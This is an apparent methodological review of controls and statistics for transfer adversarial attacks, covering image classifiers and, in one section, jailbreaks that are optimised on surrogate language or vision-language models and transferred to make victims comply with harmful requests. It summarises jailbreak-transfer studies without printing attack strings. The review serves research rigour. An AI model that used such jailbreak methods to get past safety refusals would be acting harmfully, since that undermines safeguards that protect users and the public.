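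RFA, DRA and MoreBayesian retrain or fine-tune the surrogate. With iterated FGSM, RFA was the best of the three and MoreBayesian the weakest. With the stronger base, MoreBayesian was the best and DRA the weakest, and both RFA and DRA did worse than the base alone. DRA is also the highest-scoring model-related attack in the 2026 benchmark, with an average success rate of 86.4%. Wang and colleagues used MI-FGSM as the default base for that category, so their ranking may not hold with a stronger one. (Their budget was also twice as large.)

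Researchers who test a method only on a weak base attack may abandon a good idea as well as publish a poor one. For example, SE treats the layers of a vision transformer as an ensemble of networks. On DeiT-B, it improved iterated FGSM by only about one point but improved the best combination of attacks by 18.

Li and colleagues tuned the added methods on 500 separate images but left the combination at its default settings, so poor tuning of the added methods is unlikely to explain the lost gains. However, they tuned on models that also served as victims, which gives an attacker more information than a strict transfer attack allows. Their conclusions held on 15 other victims, except that a different attack came first.

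### Newer attacks that do not beat older ones

Zhao and colleagues compared five attacks that alter the input image, giving each the same number of image copies (1, 5 or 20). DI, the earliest, transferred best in every case, and TI, an early attack that shifts the image, often came second. Zhao and colleagues suggest that moving or resizing the image works better than scaling its pixel values, adding noise or mixing in other images.

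The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues ranks two of these attacks in the opposite order. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Admix fooled VGG-16 on 79.9% of images and DI on 71.0%. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, which also used a ResNet-50, DI fooled VGG-19 on 99.1% and Admix on 83.5%. The original Admix averages gradients over several copies of the image, while the original DI uses one. If Wang and colleagues kept these settings, Admix could have ranked higher because it used more gradients. The studies also differ in other ways, including the use of momentum and the number of steps.

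Wang and colleagues found that many newer attacks failed to beat older ones. Among the gradient-based attacks, which change how each step uses the gradient, VMI-FGSM has an average success rate of 52.7%. Ten of the 21 attacks listed after it score lower, including AI-FGTM at 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9%. Among the attacks that transform the input, seven of the 15 listed after DEM score below its 68.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons in the original papers, which overlooked relevant older attacks.

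Some of these failures may come from unequal amounts of computation. AI-FGTM uses one gradient per step according to its formula, while VMI-FGSM also averages gradients from around the image. Doing worse than an attack that uses more computation does not show that AI-FGTM's idea is useless. AI-FGTM's average is also slightly below MI-FGSM's 38.3%, which is stronger evidence against it because MI-FGSM also computes one gradient per step. The benchmark paper recommends that future papers report and analyse how much computation attacks use, and its own rankings would be easier to interpret with that information.

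### Comparing attacks within a category

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks mainly within a category, because an attacker can often combine methods from different categories, such as a new kind of momentum and a new way of transforming the image. They also recommend testing how well such combinations work. They object to papers that compare an input transformation only with gradient-based attacks, which tend to transfer less well.

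Zhao and colleagues had taken a similar approach in 2022. They sorted attacks into five categories and tested each with only its core algorithm, even if the original paper had combined it with others:

- Gradient stabilisation uses momentum or related methods to steady the steps.
- Input augmentation computes gradients on altered copies of the image.
- Feature disruption changes the image's representation in the surrogate's inner layers.
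- Surrogate refinement retrains or modifies the surrogate.
- Generative modelling trains a network to produce the perturbations.

Comparing an attack only with others in its category makes it easier to see which idea causes an improvement, but it can hide a better attack of another kind. In the 2026 benchmark, the best gradient-based attack, MEF, averages 77.5%, while OPS, which transforms the input, reaches 91.2%. A paper that compared MEF only with other gradient-based attacks could truthfully call it the best of them, but a reader might conclude that it was the strongest attack overall.

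Similarly, in TA-Bench, the best generative attack, GAPF, reduced the victims' average accuracy to 52.91%, while the best combination of transformations and momentum reduced it to 31.14% with the same ResNet-152 surrogate. The two attacks were close on VGG-19, where accuracy was 6.20% under GAPF and 7.14% under the combination, but far apart on ViT-B, where it was 85.76% and 49.48%.

Comparing a targeted attack only with other methods designed for targeted attacks can leave out a strong competitor. In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, the highest average is 56.6%, achieved by L2T, an untargeted method that learns which input transformations to combine. The best method designed for targeted attacks, Everywhere Attack, averages 41.3%, although Wang and colleagues write that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform untargeted ones in these tests.

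The boundaries between categories are also partly arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues classify variance tuning as input augmentation, Li and colleagues as a change to the gradient computation, and Wang and colleagues as a gradient-based attack. Variance tuning performs worse than DI with equal computation in Zhao and colleagues' study, but many newer attacks fail to beat it in Wang and colleagues' study. Authors who could choose their attack's category could therefore also choose a baseline that is easier to beat.

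The right comparison depends on the claim. To show that a new component improves attacks, researchers should compare it with similar components using the same amount of compute, and test whether it still helps when added to an already strong attack. To show how vulnerable a victim model is, they should include the strongest attack of any kind that they can run, since an attacker has no reason to stick to one category.

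### How the surrogate can reverse a result

A change that strengthens an attack on one surrogate may weaken it on another, so results from a single surrogate can mislead. LinBP, for example, changes how gradients pass backwards through the surrogate. In TA-Bench, adding it to the best combination on ConvNeXt-B reduced the victims' accuracy from 33.64% to 18.81%, but on EfficientNetV2-M it raised the accuracy from 52.98% to 90.10%, so the attack almost stopped working.

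The surrogate's training can have the same effect, even if its architecture stays the same. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) tested MI-FGSM with the random resizing and padding from DI, which many newer attacks also use. The attacks had a budget of 16/255 and targeted a Swin-B from six ResNet-50 surrogates, one trained normally and five trained adversarially with different budgets.

| Surrogate's training budget | Success without DI | Success with DI | Change in points |
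|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

DI strengthened the attack with the ordinary surrogate but weakened it with every adversarially trained one. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 and nearly absent on CIFAR-100. As a possible explanation, Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing distorts the gradient of any network, but only ordinary networks have gradients noisy enough for the averaging to compensate. The effect might also help explain why RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, gained so little from TA-Bench's best combination, which includes DI.

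The surrogate mattered more than the attack here. Switching the surrogate from ordinary training to adversarial training with a budget of 0.5/255 raised MI-FGSM's success rate by 47 points, while adding DI with the ordinary surrogate raised it by 13. Plain PGD from a robust Swin-B was similarly effective in the experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues. A new attack tested with a slightly robust surrogate may therefore look much better than a comparison attack tested with an ordinary one, even if the attack itself is no better.

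The software library can also change the size of an improvement. In one library, adding DI to MI-FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50 raised the attack's success rate against Swin-B from 40.9% to 54.1%. In another, the rate rose only from 23.9% to 24.1%. Jiang and Chen note that the libraries have different default step sizes, numbers of steps and preprocessing. Researchers should therefore rerun a comparison attack with the new attack's settings instead of copying its success rate from another paper.

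For ResNet surrogates, Wang and colleagues recommend the newer, more robust torchvision weights. If everyone used the same weights, studies would be easier to compare. But researchers who switch have to rerun the comparison attacks too, because an advantage measured on the old weights may not hold on the new ones.

### Matching the surrogate to the victim

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks across 181 models, some undefended and others with adversarial training or another defence. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Attacks generally worked best when the surrogate and the victim were both defended or both undefended, although a few weak attacks were exceptions.

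Most earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, so they probably understated the threat to defended victims. On CIFAR-10, defended victims misclassified 12.28% of images without an attack, 16.89% under the best attack from undefended surrogates, and 29.47% under the best attack from a defended surrogate. The attack from the defended surrogate therefore added 3.73 times as much error as the one from undefended surrogates.

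Fenaux and colleagues report an understatement of 4.22 percentage points on ImageNet. The error rates were 32.01% and 36.41%, a difference of 4.40 points. The reported figure is lower because it comes from a game in which the defender keeps the choice of model secret and sometimes uses an undefended one.

The choice of surrogate also changed which attack looked best. Against defended CIFAR-10 victims, OPS ranked first of the nine attacks when the surrogates were undefended. With the defended surrogate of median robustness, it came fifth, and VNI-FGSM, another attack with variance tuning, came first. Part of this change may have arisen because the attacks did not all use the same undefended surrogates, since Fenaux and colleagues used those named in each attack's original paper where possible.

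Defended surrogates worked poorly against undefended victims in this study. On ImageNet, the average error of these victims was 57.43% with undefended surrogates and at most 32.38% with a defended one. Jiang and Chen found the opposite on four undefended ImageNet victims, where MI-FGSM succeeded on 76.0% of images with a robust surrogate and 44.0% with an ordinary one. A likely reason is the perturbation budget, which was 16/255 in their experiments and 4/255 in this study. The budget used to train the surrogate matters too. In Jiang and Chen's table, the surrogate trained with a budget of 8/255 was only about three points better than the ordinary one before they added DI.

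## Controls for language and vision-language models

Developers train many language models, including vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to refuse harmful requests. An input that gets a model to comply anyway is called a jailbreak. In a typical transfer test, researchers optimise a short string or an image on a surrogate, add it to requests that the victim should refuse, and measure how often the victim complies. Clean errors and general damage can inflate this rate, as they can with image classifiers, but they are harder to measure here.

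Text has no pixel values, so experimenters cannot use a norm to match the sizes of two perturbations. The nearest substitute is length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model takes as input. Models split text differently, so a string of 20 tokens on the surrogate may be 27 tokens on the victim. Experimenters should therefore count tokens on the victim when matching the length of a control string to that of the adversarial string.

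The victim's answers can also change from run to run, because most models choose each token partly at random. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports that this randomness alone made success rates fluctuate by about ±10% across many models, even without an adversarial image. Counting a request as a success if any of its answers succeeds inflates the rate, as it does with repeated draws of noise.

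Finally, a free-text answer has no label to compare with the correct one, so a judge has to read it and decide whether the victim model complied. In most studies, the judge is another language model.

### Errors made by the judge

A judge can count a refusal or a useless answer as a success (a false positive), or miss a real success. Let p be the true success rate, f the share of unsuccessful answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and m the share of successful answers that it misses. The measured rate q is then

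$$q = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

To estimate f and m, people have to read a random sample of the answers without knowing the judge's verdict or which condition produced each answer. Checking only the answers that the judge accepted is not enough, because it shows what share of them were wrongly accepted but not how many successes the judge missed.

A high overall agreement rate doesn't determine f either. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.65% agreement between its judge, a version of Llama 3, and human readers. If every disagreement was a false positive, f would be 1.7% if 20% of the checked answers were real successes, and 6.8% if 80% were. Either value would be good for an automatic judge. Schaeffer and colleagues tried three judges and dropped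 two, LlamaGuard 2 and the HarmBench classifier, because their verdicts often differed from the researchers' own.

Some studies use a simpler rule and count every answer that does not start with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry", as a successful jailbreak. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this rule counts nonsense as a success. A perturbation that merely confuses the victim model would be mistaken for a jailbreak, just as general image damage can be mistaken for transfer between classifiers.

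### The controls and their limits

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | The request, the victim and the judge | The effect of adding any text or image at all |
| Random token string of equal length | The length and position of the added text | Differences in fluency and in how rare the tokens are |
| Perturbation optimised for another request | Everything about the perturbation except its fit to the request | Perturbations that work on most requests |
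| Unmodified or noise image | The request and the presence of an image | The effect of patterns or visible content that optimisation adds |
| Human-checked answers | The answers themselves | Errors in conditions that nobody checked, and mistakes by the human readers |

Sending the victim unmodified requests measures how often it complies without an attack, which is the counterpart of clean error. Experimenters can then keep only the requests that the victim refuses in unmodified form, as Ball and colleagues do in their plots of transfer. This is equivalent to the clean-correct subset, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues also used for questions about images.

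Random sampling can make this filter fail. Suppose that each time a victim receives any of 1,000 requests, it has a 12% chance of complying. One clean run would remove about 120 requests, but in the next run the victim would comply with about 106 of the remaining 880 without any attack. If it always complied with the same 120 requests, one clean run would remove them all. The experimenter can find out which case is closer by sending the remaining requests to the victim again, still unmodified, and reporting how many it complies with.

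The random string tests whether any added text of the same length would weaken the refusal. It is a rougher control than random pixel noise is for images, because tokens sampled uniformly from a model's vocabulary include many rare fragments of words, code and foreign scripts. The victim may ignore such a string or respond with a question about it. An optimised string can also look like nonsense but contain more common tokens or readable phrases, which could affect the victim even if the two models shared no weakness. Two further controls can help test for this. Shuffling the optimised string's tokens preserves their rarity but breaks up phrases, while an ordinary sentence of the same length provides fluent text that was not optimised on the surrogate.

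A string optimised for another request has nearly the same fluency and rarity as the attack, so it is a better match. But it may fail as a negative control because, like a universal image perturbation, it may also work on inputs it wasn't optimised for. Ball and colleagues optimised 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests, on each of four small or medium-sized open models, and then tried the strings on the other requests. Many worked, including some that had failed on their own request.

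Their results also suggest that some requests, like some images, are easier to attack than others. Some requests were vulnerable to many different strings. In 990,000 combinations per model, the similarity between the original request and the new one explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. Also accounting for differences among requests and among strings raised this to between 61% and 79%. The choice of requests can therefore raise or lower the transfer rate, especially in a small study.

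For a vision-language model, the best control image is usually the picture the optimisation started from. If that picture already shows something related to the request, replacing it with noise would remove both the optimisation and the picture's content. A run with no image is also useful, because the victim model may comply more readily with any image present.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experimenters send 1,000 harmful requests to a victim model in three conditions and collect one answer to each. People then check a random sample of the answers and estimate that the judge counts 5% of the unsuccessful ones as successes and misses no real successes.

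| Condition | Judged successful | Estimated true success |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 12% | 7.4% |
| Random tokens of equal length | 15% | 10.5% |
| Transferred attack | 22% | 17.9% |

The 22% would overstate what the attack adds, because the victim already appears to comply with 12% of the unmodified requests. About 46 of the 120 unmodified requests judged successful would be false positives. Unsuccessful answers are so common that a judge that wrongly accepts one in twenty of them can be wrong about more than a third of the answers it accepts.

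The attack beats random tokens by 7 percentage points before the correction and 7.4 after it. With 1,000 requests per condition, the 95% margin of error for the uncorrected difference is about 3.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 requests it would be about 11 points, and the same result would be inconclusive. (Both margins treat the conditions as independent samples. Comparing answers request by request would usually narrow them.)

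Uncertainty about the judge's false-positive rate affects the individual success rates more than the difference between them. If the 5% estimate came from 5 errors in 100 unsuccessful answers, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. The attack's corrected success rate would be 20.4% if the false-positive rate were 2%, and 12.4% if it were 11%. Its lead over random tokens would stay between 7 and 8 percentage points.

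This holds only if the judge makes errors equally often in every condition. A transferred attack may produce answers that agree at first but contain nothing useful, and a judge may accept these more often than plain refusals. If its false-positive rate were 5% for random tokens but about 13% for the attack, the 7-point lead would disappear. The human readers should therefore check enough answers from each condition to estimate the judge's error rates separately.

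If the judge makes similar errors in every condition, the experimenters can conclude that this string weakens the victim's refusals more than random tokens of the same length, but they cannot yet attribute the difference to a weakness the victim shares with the surrogate. If the shuffled string also scored 22%, the choice of tokens, regardless of order, would be enough to explain the result. If strings optimised for other requests scored 22%, the attack would not depend on its fit to the request, but it could still depend on something the surrogate learned. The three-point difference between random tokens and the unmodified request is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that added text alone has any effect.

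### Image attacks that failed to transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues used most of these controls in a study of more than 40 open vision-language models. They optimised each image on one of 30 models, starting from either uniform noise or a natural photograph, and compared the victim models' answers to the finished image with their answers to the starting image. Each image had to work on many harmful requests. The remaining judge, Claude 3 Opus, rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

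Every image worked on the model used to make it, but none transferred to any other model. This was true even when the surrogate and victim shared the component that processes images or the language model that generates the answer. Optimising one image on eight models at once didn't help. In three such experiments, the image succeeded on all eight surrogates when tested with requests not used in the optimisation, but it failed on every model outside the group.

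The images therefore passed the positive control on the surrogates, which several of the targeted image attacks described earlier had failed.

The researchers then tested transfer between nearly identical models. When victims started from the same weights as the surrogate but were trained on additional data, their average score rose from about 15% with the starting image to between 40% and 60% with the optimised one, compared with about 87.5% for the surrogate itself. In another test, the surrogate had been trained for one pass through the data, and the victims were versions of it trained for longer on the same data. The victim trained for three passes scored about 40%, against about 30% without an attack. That 10-point rise is no larger than the fluctuations the researchers attribute to sampling. The overall pattern is more convincing, because transfer was stronger to versions closer to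 the surrogate.

A score of 40% therefore meant a rise of at least 25 points in one experiment but only 10 in the other, and nobody could see this difference without the starting-image control. The percentages are also average ratings, not shares of successful answers. An average of 50% could mean that half of the answers were fully harmful or that all of them were mildly harmful.

Images optimised on eight models very similar to the victim achieved transfer scores close to the maximum, except when the victim had been trained in two stages instead of one. These successes show that the experiment could detect transfer, which makes the failures elsewhere more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they say that another optimisation method might have produced different findings. They do not claim that transferable image attacks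 are impossible.

### A disputed success

An earlier paper by Niu and colleagues had reported that image jailbreaks do transfer between such models. Schaeffer and colleagues aren't sure why the results disagree, but several of the possible reasons they give are missing controls:

- Niu and colleagues gave no refusal rates without an adversarial image. Their success rate of about 25% on a model called LLaVA 1 was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues had found without an attack on their own set of models.
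- They counted answers that did not begin with a refusal phrase, which could include nonsense.
- Some of their images started as pictures of harmful objects, and an answer that partly described the picture could count as a success.
- Many of the differences they reported were around 5 points, smaller than the ±10% that Schaeffer and colleagues saw from sampling.

Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA 1 the request from one published example of transfer without any image and received a nearly identical answer. The image was therefore unnecessary in that case. This was only one example, but running all the requests without an image would show how many of the other successes would also have occurred.

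### Uneven transfer between language models

Text attacks seemed to transfer more easily. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which strings optimised on open models worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the broader belief that such strings, or triggers, can jailbreak models other than the one used to create them. They found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models, which also differed significantly in how well they resisted triggers.

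A trigger can work on some victims and fail on others, so this result does not directly contradict the earlier successes. It does mean that success on a few well-known models is poor evidence of how a trigger will perform on a new one. An average over all 13 models would also hide these differences between victims, so such a study should report the transfer rate for each pair of surrogate and victim, beside that victim's rate on unmodified requests.

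Ball and colleagues, writing a year later, treat transfer between language models as well established, but their results are also uneven. Strings optimised on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than strings optimised on Qwen did to Llama. Qwen was also the model on which strings most often worked for requests other than the ones they were optimised for. Part of the asymmetry may therefore arise because almost any added string works on Qwen. Adding random tokens of equal length instead would test this.

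*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) used text instead of images to attack Prismatic, the family of vision-language models that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. Some of the attack strings transferred, most strongly between models built on language models from the same family. The paper accepts that the earlier image attacks failed to transfer, and suggests this is because text is the native input of these models, while an image acts more like a disturbance of their internal activations. Whether or not this explanation is correct, the text results are a further positive control for the image study, since they show that at least some Prismatic models are vulnerable to transferred attacks. The resistance to transfer found earlier therefore seems to apply to image attacks and not to vision-language models in general.

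### How closely reimplemented attacks match published rates

Reproducing a published success rate is a useful positive control for text attacks too, although differences in sampling, judges and default settings make an exact match unlikely. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to reimplement 30 published jailbreak attacks and tested each with the dataset and victim from one of its original experiments. Some of these attacks adapt to the victim's answers, so the results measure how reproducible jailbreak rates are, not how well attacks transfer.

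On average, the new success rates were only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual rates ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. The typical gap, in either direction, was 5.7 points. In their table, 18 of the 30 attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and six differed from it by more than 10.

The procedure also favoured a small average gap. When a reimplemented attack fell more than 10 points short, the system made another attempt to repair it, but it made no similar correction when a rate was too high. On the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the extra repairs reduced the average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points.

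Some of the remaining gaps may come from the judge, because Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o for three attacks that the original researchers had evaluated with human readers. Missing details in the original papers can matter even more. For five selected attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the agents worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when they also had the original code. The published average was 77.0%. These five included the attacks with the largest gains over their published rates, so missing details probably matter less for most of the others.

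The 7-point lead in the invented example is only slightly larger than the typical gap between a published rate and its reproduction, so it would mean little if one of the two rates had been copied from an older paper.

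## What a paper should report about its controls

When Fang and colleagues reproduced jailbreaks, success rates depended heavily on details missing from the original papers. Missing details can also make a control impossible to interpret. For example, the description "random noise" covers conditions that can produce very different error rates.

### Describing a noise baseline

*Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) lists "Additive Uniform Noise" and a "Repeated" version of it as two separate attacks, although the second is the same uniform noise with more tries. Ozbulak and colleagues explain only in their supplement that their "uniform noise" was a series of random-sign steps. Liu and colleagues state in their main text that noise transfers significantly worse than their attacks, but give the numbers only in an appendix.

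A usable description of a noise baseline needs at least:

- the distribution, such as random-sign, uniform or Gaussian
- the limit on the noise, the norm that defines it, and the size measured on the saved files, with the same measurement for the attack
- how the experimenters clipped and rounded the pixel values
- the number of draws per image, and whether the reported rate is the mean over draws or counts an image if any draw succeeds
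- whether the noise and the attack used the same images and went through the same pipeline.

Here are two versions of the same invented methods paragraph. The short one reads:

> We compare our attack with random noise.

The complete one reads:

> As a negative control, we replaced each perturbation with random-sign noise. We added +16 or −16 to every pixel value with equal probability and clipped the result to the range 0 to 255. We rounded the pixel values of the attacked and noisy images to whole numbers, saved both sets as PNG files and loaded them with the same script. Both conditions used the 1,000 images in our published list, all of which the victim classifies correctly. In the saved files, the largest change was 16 in both conditions, and the mean L2 norm (pixel values from 0 to 1) was 23.6 for the noise and 21.9 for the attack. We drew the noise five times, with seeds 0 to 4, and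 report the mean error rate because the attack also sends the victim only one version of each image. This rate was 3.0% (2.6% to 3.5% across draws). Noise changed the victim's answer on 52 images in at least one draw.

Only the second version lets a reader check that:

- the noise was at least as large as the attack, so a difference in size can't explain the attack's advantage
- the noise had as many tries as the attack
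- the 3.0% contains no clean errors
- a fault in the loading script would have affected both conditions
- the errors were concentrated on a few fragile images, because independent errors at this rate would have affected about 141 images over five draws instead of 52
- a rerun with the same seeds gives the same result.

### Describing the rest of the experiment

| What to report | Useful detail | What it lets a reader do |
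|---|---|---|
| Images | File names and the rule for choosing them | Repeat the test on the same images |
| Clean error | A figure for each victim on these images | Separate old errors from new ones |
| White-box success | A figure for each surrogate, from the saved files | Tell a failed attack from failed transfer |
| Models | Exact weights, software library and preprocessing | Load the same models |
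| Perturbation size | Largest change and mean L2 norm in the saved files | Notice a budget in the wrong units |
| Computation | Steps, gradients per step, time per image and type of GPU | Compare attacks of similar cost |
| Transfer | A rate for each pair of surrogate and victim | See which pairs produce the average |

Li and colleagues cover much of this in a short description of TA-Bench, including the step size of 1/255 and the type of GPU. Ozbulak and colleagues published statistics for every image they tested and a list of the fragile ones. Someone who uses the same photographs could report the transfer rate separately for fragile and other images without repeating the noise experiment.

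Releasing code and weights helps readers find details that a paper leaves out. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the exact model tested, since a different one makes comparisons less useful. They mention an analysis of published defences in which reimplementing them took five times as long as evaluating their security.

The running times of attacks can differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) gives the time per image for several transfer attacks with a ResNet-50 surrogate. On an L40 GPU, PI-FGSM took 0.09 seconds and ACA took 115.3 seconds. At those rates, 1,000 images would take a minute and a half with PI-FGSM and 32 hours with ACA. Both attacks took about half as long on a Blackwell GPU, so a reported time is hard to interpret unless the paper names the hardware.

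An average transfer rate over many pairs of models can hide large differences between pairs. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks to distinguish real faces from manipulated ones, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They tested transfer between all 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors. With a version of AutoAttack, the average transfer rate was 7.21%, but between detectors of the same design it was 21% to 32%, depending on the design. A study that tested only such pairs would have reported a rate three or four times the overall average.

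Mamede and colleagues also reported the share of images for which at least one eligible surrogate produced a version that fooled the victim. This "oracle" rate was 64.48% with two attacks, even though they excluded surrogates that shared the victim's design or its full set of manipulated training images. A victim trained on one kind of manipulation had 30 eligible surrogates, so the two attacks gave each image 60 tries. If random noise fooled a detector on 1% of tries and the tries were independent, it would succeed at least once on 45% of images. The main paper has no noise condition, so it is unclear how much of the 64.48% comes from the number of tries.

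### How precise a transfer rate is

A transfer rate measured on 1,000 images is an estimate of the rate on all similar images. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated so that about 95% of the intervals from repeated samples would contain the true rate. If an attack fools the victim on 500 of 1,000 images, the interval is 50% ± 3.1 percentage points.

For rates near zero, a symmetric interval can include impossible values. If noise fools the victim on 2 of 1,000 images, the usual formula gives a range from −0.1% to 0.5%. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a measured rate p̂ on n images, its limits are

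$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The interval for the true noise rate is about 0.05% to 0.7% for 2 errors in 1,000, and 2.1% to 4.3% for 30 errors in 1,000, as in the complete methods paragraph. The upper end of the second interval is about twice the lower end, but this hardly matters if the attack fools the victim on 50% of images.

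An observed rate of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Zero errors in 500 images are still consistent with a true rate of about 0.6%, because at that rate a sample that size would contain no errors about 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that none of their five models gave the attacker's target label to any image with Gaussian noise. They had only 100 images, so the true rate for each model could have been as high as 3%.

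### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Suppose attack A fools the victim on 320 of 1,000 images and attack B on 300 of the same images. Their results overlap as follows:

| | B fools the victim | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fools the victim | 275 | 45 |
| A fails | 25 | 655 |

If the experimenter treats the two rates as coming from separate samples, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of 4.1 points and a p-value of 0.33. If the attacks were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur 33% of the time, so this comparison does not show that either attack is better.

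But both attacks faced the same images, and on 930 of them they had the same result. Only the other 70 can show which attack is better. If the attacks were equally good, each of these 70 would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test compares the 45 images that only A fooled, b, with the 25 that only B fooled, c:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{20^2}{70} = 5.7$$

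The p-value is about 0.02, and the 95% interval for A's advantage is 0.4 to 3.6 points. The separate intervals for the two attacks overlap (29.2% to 35.0% for A and 27.2% to 32.9% for B), so a reader who checked only for overlap would miss the difference.

Researchers need to save the victim's answer for each image, because this test can't be run from the totals alone. If A had fooled the victim on 170 images where B failed, and B had fooled it on 150 where A failed, the totals could still be 320 and 300, but the p-value would be 0.26. The same test can compare an attack with a single draw of noise.

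*ARMOR++* (2026), a study of transferable attacks on deepfake detectors, uses Wilson intervals and an exact version of McNemar's test. It also corrects for making 12 comparisons, since one of them could easily produce a small p-value by chance. With this correction, the smallest of the 12 p-values must be below about 0.004, so the 0.02 in the example would not count as significant. The paper reports its main results as differences in percentage points and gives relative improvements only alongside them. This is also good practice for noise controls, because an attack that fools the victim on 3% of images can be called "three times as effective" as noise that fools it on 1%, even though the difference is only two percentage points.

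### Variation between images, seeds and models

The intervals above cover only variation from the choice of images, the kind that Ozbulak and colleagues measured by drawing random samples of 1,000 images. A rerun on the same images can still give a different result if the attack, the noise or the training involves random choices. The result may also change with other models.

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trains a network to generate perturbations and reports results for five random seeds. Two of the runs left the victim with 44.04% and 41.02% accuracy in one test, and with 90.48% and 90.01% in another. The seed can matter much more in one test than in another, so researchers shouldn't assume that the spread measured on one victim applies to the rest.

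In one experiment, *ARMOR++* tested each of 713 images with three seeds. It took a majority vote for each image, calculated the confidence interval from the 713 results, and reported the spread between seeds separately. Treating the runs as 2,139 independent trials would have reduced the margin of error at a 50% success rate from 3.7 to 2.1 points, even though repeated runs on the same images add no information about other images.

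A majority vote measures something slightly different from an average. If each run has a 40% chance of fooling the victim on any given image, at least two of three runs succeed on 35% of images. If the chance is 60%, at least two succeed on 65% of images. The average over seeds is the better estimate for an attacker who runs the attack once.

Transfer rates also vary between victim models, and testing more images does not reduce the uncertainty this causes. Suppose a study tests three victims on 10,000 images each and finds transfer rates of 20%, 45% and 70%. Each rate has a margin of error of at most about one percentage point. But if the three victims are a random sample from a larger group of models, the usual 95% interval for the group's average rate is 45% ± 62 points. That interval covers every possible rate, so the study provides very little information about other models.

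Mamede and colleagues had enough models to estimate this variation. Their 3,540 pairs are not independent, because every detector appears in 59 pairs as the surrogate and in 59 as the victim. They therefore used a jackknife, removing one detector at a time from both roles and recalculating the result. With G detectors, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\hat\theta_{(-g)} - \bar\theta\right)^2}$$

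where θ̂₍₋g₎ is the result without detector g and θ̄ is the average of these results. With this method, their second attack transferred better than AutoAttack by 12.31 points, with a 95% interval from 9.41 to 15.21.

The researchers trained each detector only once, so they could not measure how much the result depends on random choices in training. They also chose the six network designs themselves, so the interval is better evidence about similar detectors than about all deepfake detectors.

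### What existing guidance covers

General guidance for machine-learning papers already covers uncertainty. *AdvAD* (2025), a paper on adversarial attacks, reprints the guidelines of a conference checklist, under which authors should state what varied between the results behind an error bar, how they calculated it, and whether it shows the standard deviation or the standard error. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that include impossible values, such as negative error rates. These guidelines aren't specific to adversarial attacks, and this part of the checklist doesn't mention negative controls.

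Guidance on transfer attacks covers experimental settings more fully than controls. The recommendations in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark cover model weights, saved images and computing costs, but not a noise baseline or confidence intervals. Zhao and colleagues observe that an untargeted attack can succeed with many directions, including random ones, which is a good reason to measure how often random directions succeed. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing random noise, but only as a check on a defence in special cases.

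There seems to be no published count of how many transfer papers report a noise baseline. The closest figures come from *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of 231 studies that used generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks trained against each other) for security tasks:

| Reported in the study | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| A comparison with another method | 89.6% |
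| A test that removed a component | 13.4% |
| Repeated runs | 6.9% |
| Confidence intervals | 3.9% |
| Random seeds | 0.9% |

Most of these studies compared their method with another, but few isolated the cause of an improvement. Transfer papers may be better or worse, since they come from a field with different habits. Reviewers could easily count their noise baselines if they recorded the type of noise and the number of draws rather than just searching for the word "noise".

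### Controls cheap enough to expect in every paper

Long checklists can use up computing time that would be better spent testing another victim model, and authors can get credit just for filling them in.

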